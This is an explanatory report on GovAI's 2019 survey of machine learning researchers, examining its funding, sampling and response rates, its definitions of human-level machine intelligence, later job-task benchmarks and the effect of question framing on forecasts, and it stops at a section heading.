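# GovAI's 2019 survey of machine learning researchers on AI progress and governance

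## What was the 2019 survey, and why ask AI researchers?

In the autumn of 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then a research group at the University of Oxford, and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere surveyed machine learning researchers. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and it has produced most of the recent progress in AI. The respondents estimated when machines would outperform typical workers at nearly everything people get paid to do, which the survey team called human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They also estimated when AI would reach nearer milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, and judged whether HLMI would turn out well for humanity. In other questions, they gave their views on which governance problems matter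 most, which companies, governments and international bodies deserve trust, and which countries they might move to. In all, 524 people answered at least part of the questionnaire, as Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

All the researchers surveyed had published at one of two annual conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until late 2018) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Researchers submit full papers to these conferences for peer review, and a paper accepted there counts for about as much in a career as an article in a leading journal does in most other sciences, where conference talks matter little. The team adopted this choice of conferences from a 2016 survey. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in a short version of the governance paper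 that they chose these two because they were the largest conferences that were also widely cited and general in scope.

### Who ran it and who paid

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI says it succeeded two smaller groups, one at Yale and one at Oxford. It became an independent non-profit in 2021. GovAI explained at the time that the change was prompted by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offering Dafoe a senior role that Oxford would not allow alongside a university post. DeepMind was one of the companies whose trustworthiness respondents had rated in the 2019 survey.

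Dafoe designed the research with Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and Michael Horowitz. Anderljung worked at GovAI, and Horowitz at Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Zhang, a political scientist who was at Cornell when the first results appeared, collected the answers with Anderljung and analysed them with Noemi Dreksler of GovAI. The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019 and took the typical respondent about 17 minutes. A technical error left questions out of some people's questionnaires, so the team sent out a corrected one in March 2020.

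The 2021 governance paper lists the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative as funders. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that treats advanced AI as a potential source of serious risk, recommended £323,646 (about $430,000) to Oxford for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. Minerva is a US Department of Defense programme that funds social science relevant to national security. The University of Pennsylvania put Horowitz's Minerva award, for a project on the effects of autonomous systems, at $1.04 million. Both grants covered much more than one survey. For the forecasting work, the team also had money from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, an OECD fellowship on the future of work and the Long-Term Future Fund. The questionnaire overlaps with Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk and Minerva's in military autonomy, which is relevant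 when reading the results on safety research and on the military. The governance paper declares no competing interests.

### Three terms for reading the results

Most of the forecasts are probabilities. A *probability forecast* gives the chance that an event will happen by a certain date, such as a 20% chance that an AI will have written a bestseller by 2030. If the book appears in 2029, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Judging the forecaster requires many forecasts, to check whether the events given a 20% chance happened about that often. In the 2019 survey, each respondent gave three numbers per event, enough to sketch how the probability rises over time.

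The *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Suppose five researchers expect an event in 10, 20, 40, 50 and 500 years. The median is 40 years, but the average (the mean) is 124 because the 500-year answer raises it. Forecasts of distant technology tend to include extreme answers, so the choice between median and mean matters a good deal.

A *confidence interval* deals with a different problem. A survey reaches only some of the people it is about, and another batch of respondents would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated surveys, would produce ranges containing the true figure for the whole group 95% of the time. For the forecasts, the team used a method called bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, recalculates the result,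 and does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those results form the interval. The interval doesn't account for errors that arise because the people who ignored the invitation think differently, or because the wording of a question pushed everyone the same way. A narrow interval around, say, 2060 would mean only that the survey had measured researchers' opinion precisely, and they could all still be wrong about the date.

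### The survey of 2016

Much of the 2019 questionnaire came from the earlier survey, which Dafoe and Zhang had also worked on, along with Owain Evans and with Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI. The team developed the earlier survey's questions through interviews with machine learning researchers (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). In May and June 2016, they wrote to 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. They left the survey's subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on it.

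The 2016 definition was stricter than the later one. "High-level" machine intelligence would exist once unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave this a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. Zhang and colleagues later recomputed the figure by another method. A smaller group answered a question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They expected this much later, with a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years.

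This is odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come first or at the same time. The organisers' own page on the survey, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), points out the contradiction. Each respondent may have been consistent, since different people answered the two questions. But a 77-year gap between two nearly equivalent wordings suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and formed one from whatever the question drew their attention to.

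The paper also reported that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who studied in North America expected it in 74. Respondents gave 20 of 32 specific milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached within a decade. The median respondent gave a 20% probability to an "extremely good" long-run outcome and 5% to an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction.

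Polls of this kind predate both surveys. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, the British AI researcher Donald Michie (1973) published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. According to AI Impacts (2015), they split into three groups of roughly similar size, which expected machines to reach human level in 20 years, in 50 years, or later than that. Among those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk was negligible and most of the rest thought it was substantial. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey on human-level AI from the next three decades, but by 2022 the GovAI team could count 19 such surveys.

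### Why researchers, and whether to believe them

The GovAI team gave two reasons for surveying AI researchers. The first was that researchers work closely with the technology, so they may notice new risks early and can work on technical remedies. The second was that researchers shape the governance of AI "through their work, advocacy, and choice of employment", as Zhang and colleagues wrote in the journal version of the governance paper. Their example was Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer vision project. In 2018, some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The team also had older precedents in mind, since networks of scientists had helped create the norms by which states manage nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals.

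None of this shows that researchers can predict the future. Knowing a subject does not reliably make someone good at forecasting it over the long term. Grace and colleagues cited a long-term study by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts predicted political outcomes worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. Forecasts about AI have failed too. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* recounts a claim that John McCarthy, a founder of the field, started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

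Grace and colleagues replied that single breakthroughs may be unpredictable, but progress over longer periods has been surprisingly regular in computer hardware, genomics, solar energy and some measures of AI performance. Experts could draw on those trends. They added that combining many people's predictions is usually more accurate than relying on one person chosen at random. And since the respondents expected many milestones within ten years, anyone could later check how accurate they had been.

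The argument for pooling forecasts is weaker than it looks, because averaging cancels errors that run in different directions but not an error that most of the field shares. A forty-year forecast also takes more than knowing how today's algorithms fail, since the date will depend on investment and the price of computing too. The case for asking about governance seems stronger. Researchers can report which employers or projects they object to without predicting anything, although those who say in a questionnaire that they would resign don't have to follow through.

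Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues presented the 2019 forecasts in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They acknowledged that leading experts in a subject do not necessarily make the best forecasts, and that respondents' answers had shifted with the framing of the question. They still defended the survey as a record of what the people building AI think about its future, since those beliefs may affect what they choose to work on. This reason would hold even if the forecast dates proved badly wrong.

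### What appeared when

The results came out in parts, starting with the migration study in May 2021, at a conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES). *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) found that the United States was by far the most popular destination. Of the researchers living elsewhere, 58% thought they had a more than 25% chance of moving there within three years, compared with 35% for the United Kingdom and 28% for Canada. Professional opportunities mattered to 91% of respondents when they thought about moving. Yet 69% of those living in the United States said that visa and immigration problems seriously hampered AI research there.

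The governance results followed in August 2021 in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), and a five-page version appeared in July 2022 in the proceedings of IJCAI, a long-running general AI conference. The last new results were the forecasts, the part most directly comparable with 2016. Their paper is dated 10 June 2022, nearly two years and eight months after the main survey closed. Outsiders could not have worked out the forecasts sooner, because the team had promised respondents privacy and did not release individual answers.

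This delay mattered more than it would for most subjects because AI had changed so much by the time the forecasts were published. When the respondents answered in the autumn of 2019, OpenAI had not yet released the full version of its text generator GPT-2. By the time anyone could read their answers, its far larger successor, GPT-3, was two years old. Readers also had to remember that "in ten years" meant 2029, not 2032. At least one of the forecast events had already happened. In March 2020 DeepMind published a system that beat the human benchmark on Atari video games. The respondents had given this a 50% chance of happening by 2024.

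Newer forecasts soon followed. On 12 June 2022, two days after the date on the paper, AI Impacts began collecting responses from a new group of NeurIPS and ICML authors, and it posted the results in early August. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) returned to the 2016 definition of HLMI and to nearly all of the 2016 questions. It cautioned that the GovAI team had reworded so many questions in 2019 that much of the 2019 data could not be compared directly with the 2016 or 2022 survey.

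## Who was asked, and how well do they represent the field?

The team wrote to 2,652 researchers it had not surveyed before who had a paper at ICML in July 2018 or NeurIPS that December. Their answers make up the cross-sectional sample, which shows opinion at one point in time. The team also wrote again to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Those who replied form the panel sample, which, unlike two separate cross-sectional samples, can show whether individuals changed their minds.

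One in ten respondents won a $250 gift card in a lottery, an average of $25 each for about 17 minutes' work. The main round closed in October 2019, but respondents completed the corrected questionnaire between 10 and 14 March 2020, as Zhang and colleagues explained in the forecasting paper. The five-month gap is harmless for most questions, but it could matter for forecasts of what would happen within a year, since that year ended in autumn 2020 for some respondents and in March 2021 for others.

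### Seventeen per cent or twenty?

The team's papers all report 524 responses but differ on how many people were asked. In the governance paper, Zhang and colleagues counted 524 responses from 3,030 people, a rate of 17%, and listed the 2016 respondents as one of the groups included. The five-page version of that paper and the migration study by Zwetsloot and colleagues give the same figures. In the forecasting paper, however, Zhang and colleagues calculated a rate of 20% by counting the 524 responses as coming from the 2,652 new contacts alone, and reported another 84 responses from the 352 people in the panel, a rate of 24%.

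Each division is correct, but the two descriptions of the 524 people contradict each other. If the 524 include the 84 panel members, only 440 came from the new contacts, and the response rate among those contacts was 16.6%. If all 524 were new contacts, adding the panel brings the total to 608, and the response rate for the whole survey was 20% of 3,030, not 17%. The 2,652 new contacts and 352 old respondents also total only 3,004, 26 fewer than the 3,030 invited, and any overlap between the groups would widen that gap.

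It seems more likely that the 524 include the panel. The governance and migration papers both describe the sample that way, and 3,030 makes sense only as a count of both groups, but the published text isn't conclusive. The uncertainty makes little difference, because on either reading at least four in five of the new contacts didn't answer.

### From 524 answers to 289

The forecasts come from 296 of the 524 respondents. Respondents could skip any question, and 214 did not answer the forecasting questions at all. The team removed another 12 whose probabilities went down as the time allowed went up. Those answers were inconsistent, because an event with a 40% chance of happening within 10 years must have at least a 40% chance of happening within 20. The team also removed two people who had typed unintelligible text instead of numbers. Of the 296 who remained, 289 had forecast human-level machine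 intelligence, and the other seven presumably forecast only the nearer milestones.

The survey's best-known result, the date for HLMI, comes from about 11% of the new contacts. Nearly all the loss after the invitation stage came from people skipping the questions, and very little from the team discarding bad answers. Some of this loss may only reflect how respondents were counted. If the 524 include the panel, 84 of the 228 missing people belong to a group that answered a differently worded HLMI question and whose forecasts the team analysed separately. The remaining 144 would still be about a third of the new respondents. People who feel able to estimate a date for HLMI may well think differently about it from people who skip the questions.

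Of the 296 forecasters, 198 had published at ICML and 108 at NeurIPS, including 10 who had published at both. This imbalance is probably not serious, because the team found no significant link between a person's conference and the date they gave for HLMI. But the team's estimate of that link was very imprecise, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

Of the 84 panel members who replied, 49 gave usable HLMI forecasts that the team could match to their 2016 answers. That is 14% of the 352 original respondents, or 3% of the 1,634 people invited in 2016. Of these 49, 27 answered one version of the HLMI question and 22 answered another. Only 41 panel members gave usable milestone forecasts. With numbers this small, a few people changing their minds can change the result a lot.

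Some questions got more answers. Across the two samples, 373 people answered the question about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, perhaps because they didn't have to give dates.

### Why many governance results rest on 100 to 180 answers

Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. For example, each rated the importance of five governance problems picked at random from a list of 13. Each likewise rated five organisations from a longer list, considered three of seven kinds of research material that scientists might share, and gave a view on two of three military uses of AI. Asking everyone every question would have made the questionnaire much longer, and busy people are more likely to abandon a long one.

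If all 524 people had answered the question about governance problems, each problem would have received about 200 ratings (five thirteenths of 524). But some respondents stopped early or chose "don't know", and the list of organisations was longer, so many of the governance results are based on roughly 100 to 180 answers. The milestones received even fewer, an average of 36.5 forecasts each, because each person forecast three out of more than 20.

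Assigning items to respondents at random doesn't bias the results, but it makes them less precise because fewer people answer each item. If half of the respondents agree with a statement, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60% with 100 answers and from about 43% to 57% with 180. With all 524, it would run from about 46% to 54%. A small gap between two companies' trust ratings may therefore be due to chance, especially as many of the people who rated one company never saw the other.

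The governance results look slightly more precise than they are because Zhang and colleagues replaced "don't know" and blank answers with the overall average when they calculated summary figures. This kept those respondents in the analysis but made opinion look more uniform than it was. The effect should be small where few people answered "don't know".

### Did the people who answered differ from those who didn't?

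A survey with a 17% response rate can be accurate if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Its results are skewed when the decision to respond is correlated with the opinions being measured, a problem called *non-response bias*.

To check whether respondents differed from non-respondents, the team drew a random sample of 446 people who had not responded and searched public sources for details of their careers. It collected the same details for the respondents. These included the h-index, which combines productivity with influence. A researcher has an h-index of 14 if 14 of their papers have at least 14 citations each.

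| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Works in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Works in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Currently a PhD student | 33% | 20% |
| Men | 91% | 89% |
| First degree from Asia | 39% | 43% |
| Works in North America | 54% | 59% |
| Works in Europe | 33% | 28% |
| Works in Asia | 12% | 12% |

Respondents were more junior than non-respondents. A third were still studying for a doctorate, and the typical non-respondent had about 60% more citations than the typical respondent. After a correction for testing many traits at once, the two groups differed statistically significantly in h-index, citations, academic work and PhD study, but not in gender or region. When the team put all the traits into a single regression, which estimates the contribution of each while holding the others fixed, only a low h-index and a job in academia were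 still associated with responding. Doctoral students have had little time to collect citations, so PhD study and a low h-index partly measure the same thing.

Respondents and non-respondents were almost equally likely to work in industry, so the table doesn't suggest that industry is under-represented. One person can have both a university post and a company job, and at least 15% of respondents must have had both, compared with at least 4% of non-respondents. The sample therefore over-represents people with a university affiliation, many of whom also work for companies. Zwetsloot and colleagues noted that surveys of AI talent commonly lean towards academics.

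Overall, the team wrote, "we did not see evidence of concerning levels of response bias". It also wrote that its survey had more respondents, a higher response rate and wider global coverage than the other surveys of AI researchers it had reviewed. The response rate claim seems inconsistent with the 2016 survey, whose 21% rate was higher than both 2019 figures.

The comparison gives the team's confidence some support, because it makes some worries much less plausible. For instance, men and women responded at similar rates, and researchers in Asia were no less likely to respond than others. Some evidence also suggests that the known imbalances had little effect on the results. In the forecasting data, neither a researcher's citation count nor a job in academia predicted the date they gave for HLMI. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference between academia and industry on how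 openly researchers should share their work, so the surplus of academics is unlikely to have distorted that result much.

But nobody can look up on a public web page whether a person fears advanced AI or thinks the subject is a waste of time, and these attitudes might well affect who fills in a questionnaire about AI's future and governance. Suppose that half of the respondents hold some view but only 40% of the non-respondents do. With a response rate of 20%, the true figure for everyone contacted would be 42%, so the survey would overstate it by eight points, even if the two groups had identical h-indexes, jobs and nationalities. The check also compares non-respondents with everyone who answered any part of the questionnaire, so it can't show whether the 289 people whose answers produced the HLMI date resemble those who skipped that question.

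GovAI could instead have pursued a small random sample of non-respondents with repeated reminders or much larger payments, then compared their opinions with those of the original respondents. This is expensive, but it tests directly for non-response bias.

For the panel, the team could use background details from 2016 to compare those who replied again with those who did not. The difference that stood out was that 14% of those who replied again had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not. In 2016, researchers educated in Asia had expected HLMI decades earlier than those educated in North America, so the panel probably lost a disproportionate number of people who expected it early. Comparing the 49 people with their own earlier answers is still valid, but the panel is a poor guide to what the original 352 would have said in 2019.

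The difference was no longer significant once the team controlled for other traits in a regression. That regression lists 472 people, although only 352 had answered in 2016, and the paper doesn't explain the extra 120.

### Who was never on the list?

Even if everyone had responded, the survey would have covered only people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that this may leave out product-focused industry researchers, who are less likely to publish there. The two conferences also favour machine learning over other approaches to AI, and the sample may lean towards theoretical rather than applied work. In the short version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues suggested that later surveys could add AI ethics specialists and social scientists who study the effects of AI, which might also make the sample less male.

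The gap in industry coverage matters most for the questions about what researchers would refuse to do. The petition against Project Maven drew more signatures than the team had new contacts on its list. Engineers who build and deploy systems can resign or protest just as published researchers can, but the survey provides little evidence of how many would. It is harder to guess the direction of any error in the forecasts. People who work on products may know more about the obstacles between a successful experiment and a machine that does someone's job, but they may also see capabilities that their employers haven't published.

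The sample is also limited geographically. Respondents lived in 27 countries, but of the 452 whose residence was known, 209 lived in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom and only 21 in China. Too few researchers working in China answered for the governance team to include their ratings of the American and Chinese militaries in its main comparison. Many more respondents had been educated in Asia and then moved. Since non-respondents were no more likely to work in Asia, the imbalance comes from the choice of conferences, not from nonresponse. The team used the country of a person's first degree as a rough stand-in for nationality, which can misclassify up to 20% of people.

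### What can outsiders check?

The team pre-registered its analysis, meaning that it filed a plan for analysing the data on a public website, the Open Science Framework. Readers can check such a plan to see whether researchers later switched to a method that gave a more striking result. Zhang and colleagues reported that they largely followed their plan for the forecasts. They named one departure, a new way of combining people's answers, and also ran the planned method. Pre-registration guards against selective analysis, but it does not correct for bias in who responded.

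The individual answers remain private. Zhang and colleagues cited their promise to respondents and their commitment to the ethics boards reviewing the project, and said that AI researchers are a fairly small group, which makes individuals easier to recognise. This concern is reasonable, since only 22 respondents lived in Switzerland, for example, and a colleague might be able to identify someone from their country, type of employer and first degree.

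The team published detailed breakdowns by characteristics such as workplace and place of education, so readers can estimate how a result would change if the sample had contained fewer academics. Readers would need the individual records to adjust for seniority, workplace and region all at once, or to find out whether the 524 respondents include the panel.

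## What exactly were they asked to forecast, and what swayed the answers?

The 2019 survey used two definitions of HLMI, one for each sample. The panel sample saw the "high-level" definition from 2016 again (unaided machines doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers"), so the team could compare panel members' old and new answers. The team told them to consider what was feasible, regardless of adoption, and to assume science would continue without major disruption.

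The newly contacted researchers saw a "human-level" definition instead. As Zhang and colleagues worded it, machines reach HLMI when they can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks (more than 90% of them) better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The relevant tasks were those in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Its entry for lawyers has 22, including drafting wills and supervising legal assistants. O\*NET now has 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations, by the count in Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*. (Mercor is a company that hires professionals to train and test AI models.)

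Neither definition needs a single machine that can do everything. Thousands of specialised systems would be enough.

The 2016 team took an earlier survey's definition, a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and deliberately made it stricter. AI Impacts explained that this was partly because people might have taken the older wording to mean a fairly low level of performance. The 2019 definition, with its typical worker and its "almost all", was closer to the older definition than to the 2016 one.

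### Which definition is easier to meet?

A few hard cases bring out the differences.

| Case | 2016 definition | 2019 definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work better than people but costs more | Not HLMI | Can be HLMI |
| Robots lag behind at physical work | Not HLMI | HLMI only if all failures together stay under 10% of tasks |
| AI beats typical workers but loses to the best | Not HLMI, on the natural reading | Can be HLMI |
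| Jury service | Machines must still do a juror's thinking better; only their acceptance on a jury doesn't matter | The whole task drops out |
| The last 5% of tasks resist automation | Not HLMI | HLMI |

The 2019 definition is easier to meet in every row, though by different margins. It still requires machines to do much of the physical work. The ten per cent of tasks it can leave out is about 1,880 on today's O\*NET list, which would not cover everything that builders, cooks, cleaners, nurses and mechanics do with their hands. Both definitions therefore require capable robots, but the 2019 one could be met even if robots still couldn't fit a pipe in an awkward corner.

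HLMI in the 2019 sense could arrive while machines still failed at 5% of tasks. An average O\*NET occupation has about 20 tasks, so if those failures were spread evenly, every occupation would still need a person for about one task. Under the 2016 definition, HLMI would not have arrived while any occupation still needed a person.

The 2016 wording doesn't make clear whether "human workers" means average workers or the best ones. Grace and colleagues described their definition as requiring machines to be better than humans at all tasks, which suggests the best. The wording also sets no date for the comparison, so if accountants get better at their jobs by using AI, the human standard rises along with the technology. The 2019 definition avoids this by comparing machines with people who did the work in 2019.

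Both definitions are unclear about jobs that people want humans to do. The 2019 team told respondents to ignore tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans". Jury service is a clear example, but a respondent might also count preaching, childcare or psychotherapy, which would exclude many tasks from the forecast.

Two parts of the 2016 wording could have produced earlier forecasts. "Think feasibility, not adoption" made it explicit that a system counts even if nobody buys it. New respondents read only that machines must be "able to perform" the tasks, which is also about ability, but someone could take it to require finished products in the real world. The 2016 assumption about science also let researchers ignore any chance of a war or a depression halting AI research for decades, which they had to allow for under the 2019 wording.

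The easier definition should give earlier dates, all else being equal, but mentioning occupations seems to make people more cautious. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that the 2016 respondents who had to consider several specific jobs first gave much later dates. The 2019 definition pointed respondents to a database of tasks in current occupations, which might have had a weaker version of the same effect. The survey can't show whether it did, because each sample saw only one definition.

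### How could anyone tell that HLMI had arrived?

A literal test of the 2019 definition would take an enormous amount of work. Someone would have to go through O\*NET, remove the tasks reserved for humans, find out how well the median paid worker did each remaining task in 2019, and compare that with a machine's work. Machines would have to do better than the median worker on more than 90% of those tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not specify whether all tasks count equally or are weighted by working hours, so two careful testers could reach different conclusions from the same results.

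OpenAI's GDPval benchmark does a small part of this job. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experienced professionals in 44 occupations turn their own work into 1,320 tasks and match each one to O\*NET. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared an AI's finished work with a human's, with neither labeled. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

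GDPval's 84.9% can't be compared directly with the 90% in the definition of HLMI, so it doesn't show that HLMI is close. It is a share of comparisons, not of O\*NET tasks, and it counts ties, whereas the definition requires machines to be better. On the other hand, the median worker should be easier to beat than the humans in GDPval, who had 14 years of experience on average and a record of recognition and promotion. The verdicts are also noisy, since two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

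GDPval's omissions are a bigger problem. OpenAI picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks could be done on a computer. GDPval therefore excludes manual work, and it also leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, proprietary software, personal data or talking to other people. Each task comes with full instructions, while in a real job much of the effort goes into finding out what needs doing. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it did worse.

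Other benchmarks fill only some of these gaps. Mercor matched 29 of them to O\*NET and found that they covered 924 tasks, about 5% of its list. It estimated that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor calls these results provisional, and they probably understate the coverage, because its list of benchmarks is incomplete and leaves out those on which the best models score near the maximum. Even if the true figure were several times higher, perfect scores on every benchmark would fall far short of 90% of tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) added 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval had left out, such as purchasing managers and environmental scientists, which brings the total to 80 of 923 occupations.

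Some newer tests are closer to the definition in one respect but further from it in another. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, tested 12 junior accountants, who are nearer to the median worker than GDPval's veterans. They worked without AI, as accountants did in 2019, and scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in less than ten minutes. But the test had only four tasks, all simplified and well defined. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the work that their colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI regularly do, including gathering the context. The best models averaged 65%.

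Scores also depend heavily on which work the testers choose. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that O\*NET is the wrong basis for a benchmark, because AI will earn most of its early revenue in a few lucrative fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12% on its test. Testing those fields may be a good way to track the frontier, but it reveals little about HLMI in the 2019 sense, which is about typical workers across the whole economy. Rankings of models against each other have a similar limitation. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Opus 5.5 leads a version of GDPval scored with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but those ratings don't show how it would do against a person.

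In September 2026, OpenAI said that its new model GPT-6 Astra probably marked the beginning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the company's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles the 2019 definition of HLMI, but "most" is a lower threshold than 90%, and OpenAI's definition isn't based on a fixed list of tasks. OpenAI's announcement also didn't include a GDPval score for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

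The results so far are good evidence that AI can beat a typical worker at many well-specified computer tasks. None of these tests covers enough of O\*NET to show that HLMI has been achieved, and the most obvious gap is physical work.

### Two ways of asking for the same forecast

The team also varied the form of the question. It either gave a date and asked how likely HLMI was to exist by then, or gave a probability and asked for the date by which it would be that likely. Both forms give points on the same curve, which shows the probability a person assigns to HLMI existing by each year.

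In the *fixed-years* framing, new respondents gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, while panel members gave it for 10, 20 and 40 years. The 40 began as a typo in the 2016 survey, according to AI Impacts, and the team kept it in 2019 so the answers would be comparable. In the *fixed-probabilities* framing, both samples gave the number of years until HLMI would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability.

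The two framings are logically equivalent, so someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 40 years should say so under either one. But in 2016, when the team split the sample between the framings, the median respondent asked for a date gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent asked about 40 years gave it only 30%.

The two groups disagreed more about events that seemed further away. Both gave an even chance of automating truck driving within 10 years. For surgeons, the fixed-probabilities group gave an even chance within 30 years, and the fixed-years group within 50. For AI researchers, one group gave an even chance within 50 years, and the other only a 10% chance. Grace and colleagues found framing effects in all their forecasting questions, and Grace reported the same pattern in earlier tests on workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk,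 an online marketplace for small jobs.

### What predicted an individual's forecast?

The 2019 survey provided a new test of the framing effect. Zhang and colleagues ran regressions on the 289 new respondents who had forecast HLMI, to see which characteristics were associated with earlier or later dates. They used the logarithm of the number of years until each person's 50% date, a common choice when a few answers are very large.

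| | Coefficient | Reading in the paper | Correct conversion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities framing, compared with fixed-years | −0.570 | 57% shorter | 43% shorter | 17% to 61% shorter |
| First degree from Asia, compared with North America | −0.472 | 49% shorter | 38% shorter | 2% to 60% shorter |

The paper overstates both effects because it treats the coefficients as percentages. In a model of this kind, a coefficient *b* multiplies the predicted number of years by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>. For the framing, *e*<sup>−0.570</sup> is about 0.57, so the fixed-probabilities group's timelines were about 43% shorter than the other group's. If someone answered 50 years under the fixed-years framing, the model would predict about 28 years under the other framing. The paper's reading, a 57% reduction, would give 21 or 22.

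Reading a coefficient as a percentage is accurate enough when the coefficient is small. A coefficient of −0.05 means 4.9% shorter, which is close to 5%. At −0.570, this reading is off by 14 percentage points.

The paper also attributes the "49% shorter" figure for Asia to the model with only demographic variables, where the coefficient is −0.472, but the figure seems to come from the full model, where the coefficient is −0.495. The choice of model makes little difference after conversion, since the full model gives 39% shorter and the demographic one 38%. The text describes framing as the only significant predictor in the full model, but the paper's table also marks the Asian coefficient in that model as significant.

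Little else predicted when people expected HLMI. Those who knew more about AI safety didn't give clearly different dates, and neither did those who expected HLMI to turn out well.

None of these results remains statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues asked anyone citing them to say so. If researchers test 20 predictors that have no real effect, about one will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The team used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The framing effect came close to passing. A coefficient that large relative to its error would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000, and Holm's method requires about 3 in 1,000 if the 16 predictors in the full model count as one set of tests. The result for Asian degrees, at about 4 in 100, was far from passing.

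The caveat is fair, but it should count less against these findings than it would if they were new, and it shouldn't count equally against both. The framing effect had already appeared across the 2016 questions, and the framing respondents got didn't depend on their characteristics, so it is hard to see what else could explain the difference. The regional gap was also very strong in 2016, much too large to put down to chance. But it is a correlation, and studying in Asia may go along with other things the survey didn't measure. The wide intervals show that the size of both effects is still very uncertain.

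### Why would the framing matter?

Zhang and colleagues left this question to future research. One plausible explanation is that the fixed-probabilities framing assumes HLMI will arrive. A respondent who sees a 30% chance that it never will cannot truthfully say when it becomes 90% likely, and may just give a large number of years. In the fixed-years framing, the same person can give low probabilities for every date. This would explain why the framings produced similar estimates of when there would be an even chance of automating truck driving, which few people thought impossible, but very different estimates for automating the work of AI researchers.

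People may also take hints from the numbers in the question. Asking about 10, 20 and 50 years could suggest that 50 years is a long time and that a cautious person need not be sure the event will have happened even by then. Asking about a 50% and a 90% chance makes high probabilities seem normal.

Part of the gap in 2019 could also come from the analysis. Someone who gives HLMI a 30% chance within 50 years hasn't given a 50% date, so the team had to estimate one by extending a fitted curve beyond the last answer. A different type of curve could give a very different date. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2016 gap between 30% and 50% at 40 years appears in the raw answers.

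A future survey could test the first explanation by letting people in both groups state the probability that HLMI will never exist. If the gap then shrank, the assumption that HLMI must arrive would be a large part of the cause. Until the effect is better understood, it is hard to know which group to believe. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which framing produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. The 2019 team's headline date of 2060 also combines both framings and would probably have been earlier if everyone had answered the fixed-probabilities version.

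## When did they expect human-level AI, and how was the date computed?

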